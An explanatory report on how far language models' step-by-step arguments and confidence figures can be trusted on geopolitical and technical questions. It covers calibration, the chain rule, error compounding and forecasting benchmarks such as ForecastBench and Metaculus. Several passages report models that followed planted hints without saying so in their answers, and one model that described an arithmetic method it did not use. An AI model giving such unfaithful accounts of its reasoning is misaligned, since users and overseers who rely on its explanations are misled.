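# Can a language model's step-by-step argument be trusted on geopolitical and technical questions?

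## What is there to trust in a language model's step-by-step argument?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its developers train it on very large amounts of writing, then train it further to answer questions. People now ask language models whether a ceasefire will hold, whether a government will fall, or whether a country can master a technology by a given date. The model usually replies with an argument of several steps that ends in a conclusion, often with a figure for how sure the reader should be. How much evidence does such an argument provide for its conclusion?

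### How a model comes to write an argument

The intermediate text that a model writes on the way to an answer goes by the name *chain of thought*. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described it as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps" and showed that it helps. They put eight worked examples in front of each question, and PaLM 540B, a Google model, imitated the format. Its accuracy on a set of mathematical word problems then passed that of a GPT-3 model tuned for the task and paired with a separate checker. Each word a model has written becomes part of the input for the next one, so an intermediate result on the page can feed the steps after it. (So can an intermediate mistake.)

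A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented example. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), its reward depended on the accuracy and format of its responses. As training went on, the responses grew longer, the results improved, and the text increasingly returned to earlier points with phrases like "wait" and "alternatively".

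A reward of that kind doesn't check whether the steps between question and answer are valid. R1-Zero, which was trained with it, produced reasoning that was hard to follow and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company trained the successor model, R1, first on thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding reasoning, and later added a round of reinforcement learning to bring it closer to human preferences. R1's reasoning may therefore read like the work of a careful person partly because DeepSeek trained it to read that way.

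Most readers never see a model's raw chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use its Claude models, states that no setting returns it. Programmers can request a summary written by a different model, and many Claude models return no reasoning text unless asked. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) for one answer, and offers an optional summary. The "thought summaries" described in Google's *Gemini thinking* are also condensed versions of the model's raw reasoning.

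The reader does see the *presented argument*, the step-by-step case in the final answer. The model writes it after the chain and can leave out things the chain contained. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) planted misleading hints in multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 models that expose their chains. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, the model mentioned it in the chain but not in the answer. The figure is rough because Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, and it ranged from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another.

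### An invented example: the chip argument

The example below is invented, and country A is nobody in particular. Leading-edge chips are the ones with the finest circuitry that any factory can produce at the time. Making them takes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and in the example foreign governments restrict the sale of the advanced ones to A. *Yield* is the share of chips that come off the line working. A user asks a model whether A will be making leading-edge chips in volume by the end of 2030, and the model presents this:

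> **Conclusion:** Country A will not make leading-edge chips in volume by the end of 2030 (about 90% confidence).
>
> 1. Export controls on advanced machines will hold.
> 2. Too few machines will get past the controls to allow volume production.
> 3. Country A's own machines will not be ready in time.
> 4. Older machines cannot give usable yields at the leading edge.
> 5. No other route will work.

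The argument reads well, and its conclusion more or less follows if all five premises are true. But premise 5 is one short sentence that has to cover every possibility the other four leave out, including ones nobody has thought of. "In volume" has no number attached, so two people could look at the same factories in 2030 and disagree about whether the conclusion had come true. The model also attached the 90% without deriving it from the premises.

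### Four questions inside one word

Somebody who asks whether to trust the chip argument might be asking any of four things:

- Is the conclusion true?
- Does each step have support in the evidence or in the steps before it?
- Does the text report what actually determined the model's answer? (Researchers call this *faithfulness*.)
- Does the stated confidence match how often the model is right? (This is *calibration*: of all the claims a calibrated model puts at 80%, about 80% come true.)

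These come apart, and any one of them can fail while the other three are in order.

A sound argument can reach a false conclusion, so it would be a mistake to reject a method because of one such conclusion. For example, a bag might hold nine white balls and one black, from which somebody draws one blind. A model argues from those facts, with 90% confidence, that the ball will be white. If the ball is black, the conclusion was false even though the premises were correct, the inference was sound and 90% was exactly the right number.

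Mathematics has the clearest examples of whether a model's steps support its answer, because the answer is easy to check separately from the working. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the ways a small model reached right answers by wrong reasoning. In one example, the model computes x = −5 when the correct value is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x, so the answer is still right. In the "miracle steps" of the title, the working goes wrong or breaks off, and then the correct expression appears without a derivation.

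*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks reasoning one step at a time, reports that 49.5% of the chains with at least one bad step still reached the correct answer. *GRACE* calls a step "unfaithful" if it is unfaithful to the material the model was supposed to reason from; this report calls such steps *unsupported*. Sometimes the model had added a remembered fact that happened to be right. Sometimes a later step corrected the error, which is much less worrying.

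Better models may be less likely to reach correct answers through bad reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' answers were correct about 16 percentage points more often than their reasoning, and finds in its own tests that this gap is smaller for the best and largest models. But luck is much more likely to produce a correct answer to the chip question than a correct proof, because the question has two possible answers and even a worthless argument has a fair chance of reaching the true one.

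Faithfulness can fail even when the answer is right and the stated method is valid. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers followed the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which wasn't the method it had used.

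How much this matters for the chip argument depends on how the reader uses it. A reader who can check all five premises can judge the argument on them, whatever happened inside the model. Most readers can't check them, since few people know, for example, how far along A's own machines are, so they rely partly on the model's judgment. For them, it matters a great deal whether that judgment came from the five premises or from something like the general tone of the commentary in the model's training text.

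The remaining thing to trust is calibration. Suppose a model works a hundred easy sums by exactly the method it describes, gets every one right, and gives each answer 60% confidence. Only its confidence is wrong, by 40 points. Such underconfidence does little harm, but overconfidence costs people money, or worse.

### Putting numbers on confidence

Forecasters commonly use the *Brier score*, which is the average squared distance between the stated probability and what happened:

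$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability put on claim $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A claim at 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it comes true and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't, so one miss at 0.9 counts as much as 81 hits. Putting 0.5 on every claim always gives a score of 0.25.

To calculate *expected calibration error*, one sorts claims into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of claims that came true, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of claims in its bin. Suppose a model gives ten claims a confidence of 0.9 and seven come true, a gap of 0.2. It gives another ten claims a confidence of 0.6 and six come true, so that gap is zero. The bins are the same size, so the expected calibration error is the simple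 average of the two gaps, 0.1. A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence for the same bins. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal and an overconfident one falls below it.

*Overconfidence* is average confidence minus accuracy, and it can be negative. For the twenty claims it is 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always states 1.0 and is right 20% of the time, for a calibration error of 0.8. Its overconfidence is also 0.8, because every miss is in the same direction. The two measures can differ when misses go in both directions. If eight of the claims at 0.6 had come true instead of six, underconfidence in that bin would cancel overconfidence in the other. Overall overconfidence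 would then be zero, but the calibration error would rise to 0.2.

A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can achieve a calibration error of zero by attaching the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, to every answer. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to believe. The Brier score, where lower is better, reveals this problem. Such a model would score 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%.

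The "about 90%" in the chip argument might well have been a different number if the user had phrased the question differently. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, the confidence figures that a model writes out in words are sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt, and they conflate whether the model has any internal signal of its uncertainty with whether its words convey that signal accurately.

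All of these measures require outcomes, preferably many, because a single outcome settles little. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock recalled that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 American presidential election, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. She lost, so the squared error was 0.49 for the first group and between 0.90 and 0.96 for the second. Yet somebody who gave her a 70% chance may have been perfectly calibrated, because things that are 70% likely fail to happen three times in ten.

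### Why questions like these are hard to check

A program can check the answer to a maths problem in moments, which is why a reward like DeepSeek's works there. The chip question won't be settled until the end of 2030, and some questions never will be, such as whether a war would have broken out without a particular treaty. Scoring political predictions is notoriously subjective, and "there are no control groups in history", as the Long Now Foundation (2007) put it in an account of Tetlock's research. Open technical questions can be nearly as hard to settle when the decisive experiment would cost billions or a company has the result but isn't sharing it.

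The evidence is thin and can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a phone goes on sale in A with a surprisingly advanced chip inside. Someone who expects A to catch up will conclude that A is getting around the controls or that older machines are good enough. Someone who expects A to stay behind will conclude that the chip came from a small batch made for prestige, with yields too low to be profitable. The phone is consistent with both explanations, and a language model writes fluently enough to make either one convincing.

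Human experts have long been in this position, and Tetlock measured how accurate their forecasts were. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on a project that ran for almost twenty years and involved 284 experts. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock gave them three possible outcomes for a political or economic question (for instance, that a government keeps, loses or strengthens its position after the next election) and asked them to divide ten points among the three according to likelihood. The Long Now Foundation gives a total of 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000 predictions, probably because it counts each question's three outcomes separately.

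The experts were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. By the arithmetic above, ten such claims would score an average of (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, the same as putting 50% on every claim. According to Collins's summary, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, expertise raised the experts' confidence more than their accuracy, and simple rules that predicted recent trends would continue were more accurate than the experts.

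Better forecasters differed from worse ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock calls people who apply one big idea to every subject *hedgehogs*, and people who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas *foxes*. The foxes did better both at calibration and at telling likely events from unlikely ones. But hedgehogs are more appealing on television. Tetlock said a producer will book an expert with a gripping account of a coming coup in Saudi Arabia over one who thinks things will probably go on as they are. On average, the pundits who could build a powerful narrative and project confidence in it were much worse at forecasting than the duller ones.

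None of this makes forecasting hopeless. Tetlock's research group later took part in a series of much larger tournaments that an American intelligence research agency launched in 2011, and he reads the results as evidence that people can spot forecasting talent and cultivate it. He also credits political experts with real strengths in asking good questions and imagining possible futures. And the chip argument predicts that nothing much will change, which looks like the safer bet, given his remark that people expect too much change in the short term. (He adds that they expect too little in the long term, and it isn't obvious which of those 2030 is.)

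His experts were people, and a language model needn't share their faults. Television producers don't select it for being strident, for example. But developers do train models toward answers that people prefer, as DeepSeek did with R1. If people prefer a confident story from a model as much as they do from a pundit, that training could favor confident stories too.

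## How sure can a conclusion be when it rests on many steps?

The model in the chip example gave its conclusion a probability of about 90%, with no explanation of the number. Suppose the user now asks how likely each of the five premises is, and the model gives 90% for each, assuming the premises before it are true. Multiplying the five numbers gives a probability of about 59% that the whole argument holds.

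### The chain rule

The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the share of the cases with A in which B is true as well:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). To add a third claim, treat "A and B" as a single claim and do the same again. Carrying on to n claims gives the *chain rule*:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \dots \times P(A_n \mid A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_{n-1})$$

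For the chip argument, the probability that all five premises are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.59. Although each premise looks fairly safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one is false. For all five to hold with probability 0.9, each would need a probability of nearly 0.98.

It's tempting to stop there and tell the user that the conclusion is only 59% likely. But 0.59 is the probability that the premises are all true, and the user asked about the conclusion. Country A might fail for a reason that the argument never mentions, such as a financial crisis. Or a premise might be false in a way that does A little good: the export controls could lapse in 2029, too late to equip a factory. So the calculation needs a second term:

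$$P(C) = P(\text{all true}) \times P(C \mid \text{all true}) + P(\text{some false}) \times P(C \mid \text{some false})$$

If the premises guarantee the conclusion C, the probability of C is 1 when they are all true. Suppose it is 0.4 when at least one of them is false. The premises have a 0.59 probability of all being true, so the overall probability of C is 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.4, or about 0.75.

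The 0.4 is invented, like the rest of the example, and arguments of this kind hardly ever include such a figure. The model's 90% would be right only if the figure were about 0.76, which means that A would probably fail even if the argument for its failing were wrong somewhere. That could be a reasonable belief. Perhaps few countries in A's position have ever caught up this fast. This would be evidence from the *base rate*, the frequency of such events in comparable cases. But then a large part of the confidence comes from the base rate, even though it is presented as coming from the five premises.

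Suppose the user looks into premise 3, that A's own machines won't be ready, and finds nothing to support it. If its probability drops to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the probability that all five premises hold is 0.33, and the probability of the conclusion is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.4 = 0.60. The unsupported step lowers the conclusion's probability by 15 percentage points, which is a serious drop but doesn't refute the conclusion.

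| Premises | All true | Conclusion true |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Four at 0.9, one at 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Five at 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Twenty at 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

As the premises get weaker or more numerous, the last column sinks toward 0.4 and never toward zero. (Using 0.4 throughout is a simplification. If premise 5 is the false one, some other route does work, and the conclusion is almost certainly false too.)

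### Premises that depend on each other

The reasoning so far treated each 0.9 as the probability of a premise given that the earlier premises are true. People often judge each premise on its own instead, which can give a different probability. For instance, if foreign governments keep A from buying advanced machines, A has more reason to spend heavily on building its own, so premise 3 is less likely when premises 1 and 2 are true than it is in general.

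*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying the confidences of individual steps can give the wrong probability that all the steps succeed, even when each confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the success of two steps depends on the toss of one fair coin. If both succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the steps succeed together half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the confidences are still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 1/4, but the steps never succeed together.

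If five premises each have a probability of 0.9, the chance that all are true can be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. It is 0.5 if no two premises ever fail together, because the five 10% failures then cover half of the cases. It is 0.9 if they always fail together. If the conclusion still has a 0.4 chance of being true when any premise is false, as before, its probability is between 0.70 and 0.94. The model's 90% is therefore possible, but only if the premises' failures overlap heavily.

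Lin and colleagues also give a limit on how wrong the simple product can be. Let $p_k$ be the overall chance that step k succeeds, and $R_k$ the chance that the first k steps all succeed. For n steps:

$$\left|R_n - \prod_{k=1}^{n} p_k\right| \le \sum_{k=2}^{n} |\rho_k| \sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)(1-R_{k-1})}{R_{k-1}}}$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the correlation between succeeding at step k and making no errors before it. Using the formula requires these correlations, the success rate of each step, and the chance of reaching each step without an error. All of these come from past runs in which someone has marked every step right or wrong. The result also assumes that nothing later can repair a failed step.

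The limit loosens quickly. With 20 steps at 0.9 each, a correlation of about 0.13 pushes it above 1, where it is uninformative. With five steps and the same correlation, it is about 0.08, which would be quite useful to someone judging the chip argument. But that argument concerns a single case, country A in 2030, so there are no past runs from which to estimate the correlation.

Lin and colleagues measured how much dependence between steps matters in chains of questions that a model answered within a shared context. The product of the stated confidences was far too high. Overconfidence in the single steps raised it by about 0.47, and dependence offset only about 0.05 of that. The evidence for any dependence there was weak, since it appeared in only one of four conditions, and barely. Dependence was stronger in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks in which each action builds on the ones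 before. It made a difference of 0.13 there by the twentieth step.

If the chip argument resembles the question chains, the 0.9 estimates are a bigger worry than the correlations. Tetlock's experts were right about 70% of the time when they were 90% sure. If each premise had a probability of 0.7, they would all hold with probability 0.17, and the conclusion's probability would be 0.50. Only a record of scored forecasts can show whether a model's conditional probabilities deserve more trust than the experts' estimates.

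### Why extra detail convinces people

Readers judge a story without multiplying the probabilities of its parts. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second. That answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

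When the wording for another group was "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the feminist version as more likely, so the result probably isn't just due to students taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. The fallacy does become much rarer when researchers ask how many people out of a group fit each description. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued more generally that such biases weren't really biases. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that judgments of frequency also show large and systematic biases.

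Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is more relevant to political questions than the Linda problem. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. The second group's average was more than three times as high, although both events could happen only if the suspension did.

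An invasion is a good reason to break off relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally think about how likely a break would be after an invasion, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen.

A language model can produce such reasons without limit. It could expand premise 3 to read "Country A's own machines will not be ready in time, because its lens makers will keep missing their targets". The longer version sounds better informed but is less probable, since the machines could also be late for some other reason. An accurate report that the lens makers missed their last three targets, however, would be evidence that makes premise 3 more likely. So a reader has to work out whether a detail describes something that has already happened or adds one more thing that would have to come true.

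Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge by scenarios favor an outcome that a series of likely steps would produce over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways. This fits the chip argument closely, because A might succeed with smuggled machines, homemade ones, clever use of old ones, or something nobody has thought of. None of these is a convincing scenario at 10%, but five 10% chances, each assuming the earlier ones failed, combine to give the 41% chance of success that the argument leaves open.

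### How to make anything look unlikely

People who have learned to distrust detailed stories can become too skeptical of them. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplied together, those estimates gave Trump less than a 2% chance of winning the nomination. The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that by late March 2016 he had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance. Silver's estimates for the two remaining stages would have given him at most 25%.

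The error was in the conditioning. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked the summer before, and the chances for the last two stages should reflect that. Replacing Silver's 25% with the market's 75% raises the original estimate from 1.6% to 4.7%, about three times as high. That is still low, though according to the entry, a low figure may have been reasonable in advance.

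The entry quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, who thinks the method itself is at fault. He argues that people tend to choose probabilities near the middle and few are willing to say 98%, so you can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. He advises against reasoning this way at all.

I'm normally inclined to think advice against using a theorem goes too far, but the worry about the inputs is sound.

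 The chain rule holds whatever numbers go into it, and splitting a premise shouldn't change the total. Take premise 1 and cut it into "the controls hold until 2028" and "they then hold until 2030". If the whole premise has a probability of 0.9, the two halves should get about 0.95 each. A person who gives each half 0.9 ends up with 0.81, having learned nothing new about export controls. (A consistent forecaster gives the same total either way, so splitting a claim is also a handy test.)

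The other mistake is to forget the second term. Twenty premises with a probability of 0.9 each have a 0.12 probability of all being true, but the conclusion in the table still has a probability of 0.47, because A can fail even if some of the premises are false.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that the trick also works in reverse. Someone who wants A's success to look likely can list ten independent routes to it and give each a 10% chance, which makes the chance that at least one works 65%. At 5% each, it is 40%. Few readers would notice the difference between 5% and 10% for an obscure route, but it changes the result by 25 percentage points.

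### Do long answers always go wrong?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, became known for applying the same multiplication to single tokens. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, who dispute the argument, give the usual illustration: with an error rate of 1%, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time. At 1,000 tokens the figure is about 0.004%. Reasoning models write far more than that, so on this view they should almost never be right. LeCun was still telling a New York University seminar in September 2025 that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. (An auto-regressive model is one that writes each token on the basis of the tokens before it.)

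The formula assumes that errors are equally likely at every point and independent of each other, and that the model never recovers from one. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet these assumptions. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

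Errors are not independent, and sometimes that makes a long chain of steps less reliable. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would still have been 86% after 15 turns.

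To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors there were in a model's past answers, the more new ones it made. Larger models had the same problem. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that errors on repetitive tasks increase faster than task length, with accuracy dropping sharply after somewhere between 10 and 300 items.

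Reasoning models did much better. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes didn't make later ones more likely in these models. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while DeepSeek-V3 without a chain of thought failed at four. Those are 2025 models, and newer ones have since overtaken them. A gain in per-step accuracy that barely shows on a short test can also make the feasible task ten times as long. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, a model has an even chance of getting through 69 steps, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of getting through 693.

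The assumption that a model can't recover from an early error is weaker still. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) repeats it, stating that such an error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself". A model writing in the ordinary way can't delete a token, but it can write "wait, that's wrong" and carry on from a corrected figure. A reply in the discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* likewise points out that the probability of a wrong final answer can rise in the middle of a chain of thought and fall again later.

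Arbuzov and colleagues propose that most tokens carry hardly any risk of error. Perhaps 5% to 10% are decision points, such as a factual claim or a logical connective, and the rest follow from grammar and context. Reliability then depends mainly on the number of decisions. They concede that their proposal combines other people's results and that nobody has yet fitted it to data from a single benchmark. But it fits the chip argument, where a clumsy phrase in premise 3 does no harm, while a factual error about A's machines leads to fluent text consistent with the mistake.

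The most striking counterexample to inevitable failure is a puzzle. In Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got language models through more than a million steps without a single error. They gave each step to a fresh call of the model and sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

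$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million steps, which gives a 99% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero.

Meyerson and colleagues needed steps that somebody had defined in advance, and at each step no wrong answer could be more likely than the right one. The chip question meets neither condition. Voting removes errors that differ from one attempt to the next, but it doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, because then, as Arbuzov and colleagues note, every attempt fails in the same way. If the training text is mistaken about how far along A's machines are, a model could give the same wrong answer in a hundred attempts.

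## How often do language models' forecasts of world events come true?

A mistake that every attempt shares will survive any number of repetitions, but outcomes can expose it. Several organizations now put questions about the near future to language models, wait for the answers, and score the forecasts next to those of people with strong records. In 2025 the best models were clearly behind those people. By the summer of 2026 the best AI systems were roughly level with them on questions that settle within months. (Those systems involve a good deal more than one model answering once.)

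### The ForecastBench record

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which puts 500 yes-or-no questions to AI systems every two weeks. A program writes half of them by filling in templates with data from published series, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025). One of these *dataset questions* was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a certain 30-day period than its 30-day average over the preceding year. The other half, the *market questions*, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a price or a crowd's estimate serves as a probability. One of these was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between June and September 2025. The two halves count equally toward the overall score.

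Entrants join at different times and answer different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for how hard the questions were. The human forecasts in the comparison come from *superforecasters*, people who have been among the most accurate in scored forecasting tournaments. They answered one set of questions in July 2024.

In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who was 89% sure of every answer would score about 0.10, and one who was 91% sure would score about 0.08. The general public's median forecast had fallen from second on the leaderboard to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues estimated that if the models kept improving at a constant rate, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

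GPT-4.5's top ranking was less impressive than it looked, because its prompt on market questions included the market's own forecast. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, a little earlier than expected. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. High p-values mean that the data can't distinguish the systems' accuracy from the superforecasters', which is weaker than showing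 that they are equally accurate.

AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary board that scores only those questions. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute considers the market result more significant because dataset questions involve looking up data and working out base rates, which suits language models, while market questions often concern one-off events.

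It also warned that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that comparing 2026 systems with 2024 human forecasts requires a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable every year. It announced a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026. The parity on ForecastBench is partly an estimate until people and models are scored on the same new questions.

### Contests on the same questions

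The forecasting site Metaculus doesn't need to extrapolate, because its professional forecasters ("Pros") and its bots answer the same questions in the same week. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest for early 2026. Ten Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The ten best bots, which Metaculus chose by their results on other questions, never saw the Pros' forecasts. Each side's forecasts became a single team forecast, and on a yes-or-no question the bots' score was

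$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{Pros' probability for what happened}}\right)$$

A score of zero is a draw, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for all six seasons:

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
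| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 corresponds to the bots giving about 65% to an outcome that the Pros gave 80%, and a score of −1.25 corresponds to the bots giving it 79%. The Pros' lead in the second quarter of 2025 was highly significant (p = 0.00001, according to Metaculus), but their lead in the summer of 2026 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still held the top four places on the summer leaderboard. The result also depends heavily on which bots are included, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

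An AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the public, on September 5th 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centers. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

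The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions settle within four months. Having many bots in the field also makes it more likely that one will finish first by luck. In the newsletter Telling the Future (2026), De Neufville, who works with the forecasting startup Preseen, compared such wins to exhibition results. The contest against the Pros is stronger evidence of near-parity because Metaculus picked the bot team by its results on separate questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the questions the Pros also answered.

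### How much of this is geopolitics?

A model can have a high average score and still show poor judgment on the questions a strategist cares about. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes this objection. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but it's right that dataset questions come with long histories and clear base rates, and that many market questions are similar. Some market questions concern novel geopolitical situations, but others are about the price of a commodity on a given date. The questions that have resolved so far also tend to have short horizons.

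Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* cites a survey report in which many forecasters wrote that AI struggles with geopolitical judgment where data are sparse. The company also considers the contest unfair to people, because the superforecasters of 2024 answered many questions under severe time limits and without working in teams, while AI developers now know exactly what the dataset questions look like and can practice on them.

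Some of these complaints can be answered. When Good Judgment wrote in April 2026, superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the *Brier Index*. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so putting 50% on every question scores 50. By August, Cassi's system led the superforecasters by 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts in between, but *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that the published scale shifts with the difficulty of the question pool. Metaculus's Pros had fresh questions, three days and a place to confer, and they still came close to a draw with AI.

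Metaculus's headline score combines all topics, so it doesn't measure how well models forecast geopolitical events in particular. Metaculus includes geopolitical questions, but the two it gives as typical are how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public.

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, did separate the topics. They gave four models, the newest of them GPT-5, 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, with 25 on each of six topics. The models couldn't search. In a second run, Karkar and Chopra added up to ten news snippets from before each question's creation date. These are GPT-5's results:

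| Topic | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Politics | 64% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Technology | 68% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Entertainment | 52% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Finance | 56% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Sports | 52% | 0.28 | 0.23 |

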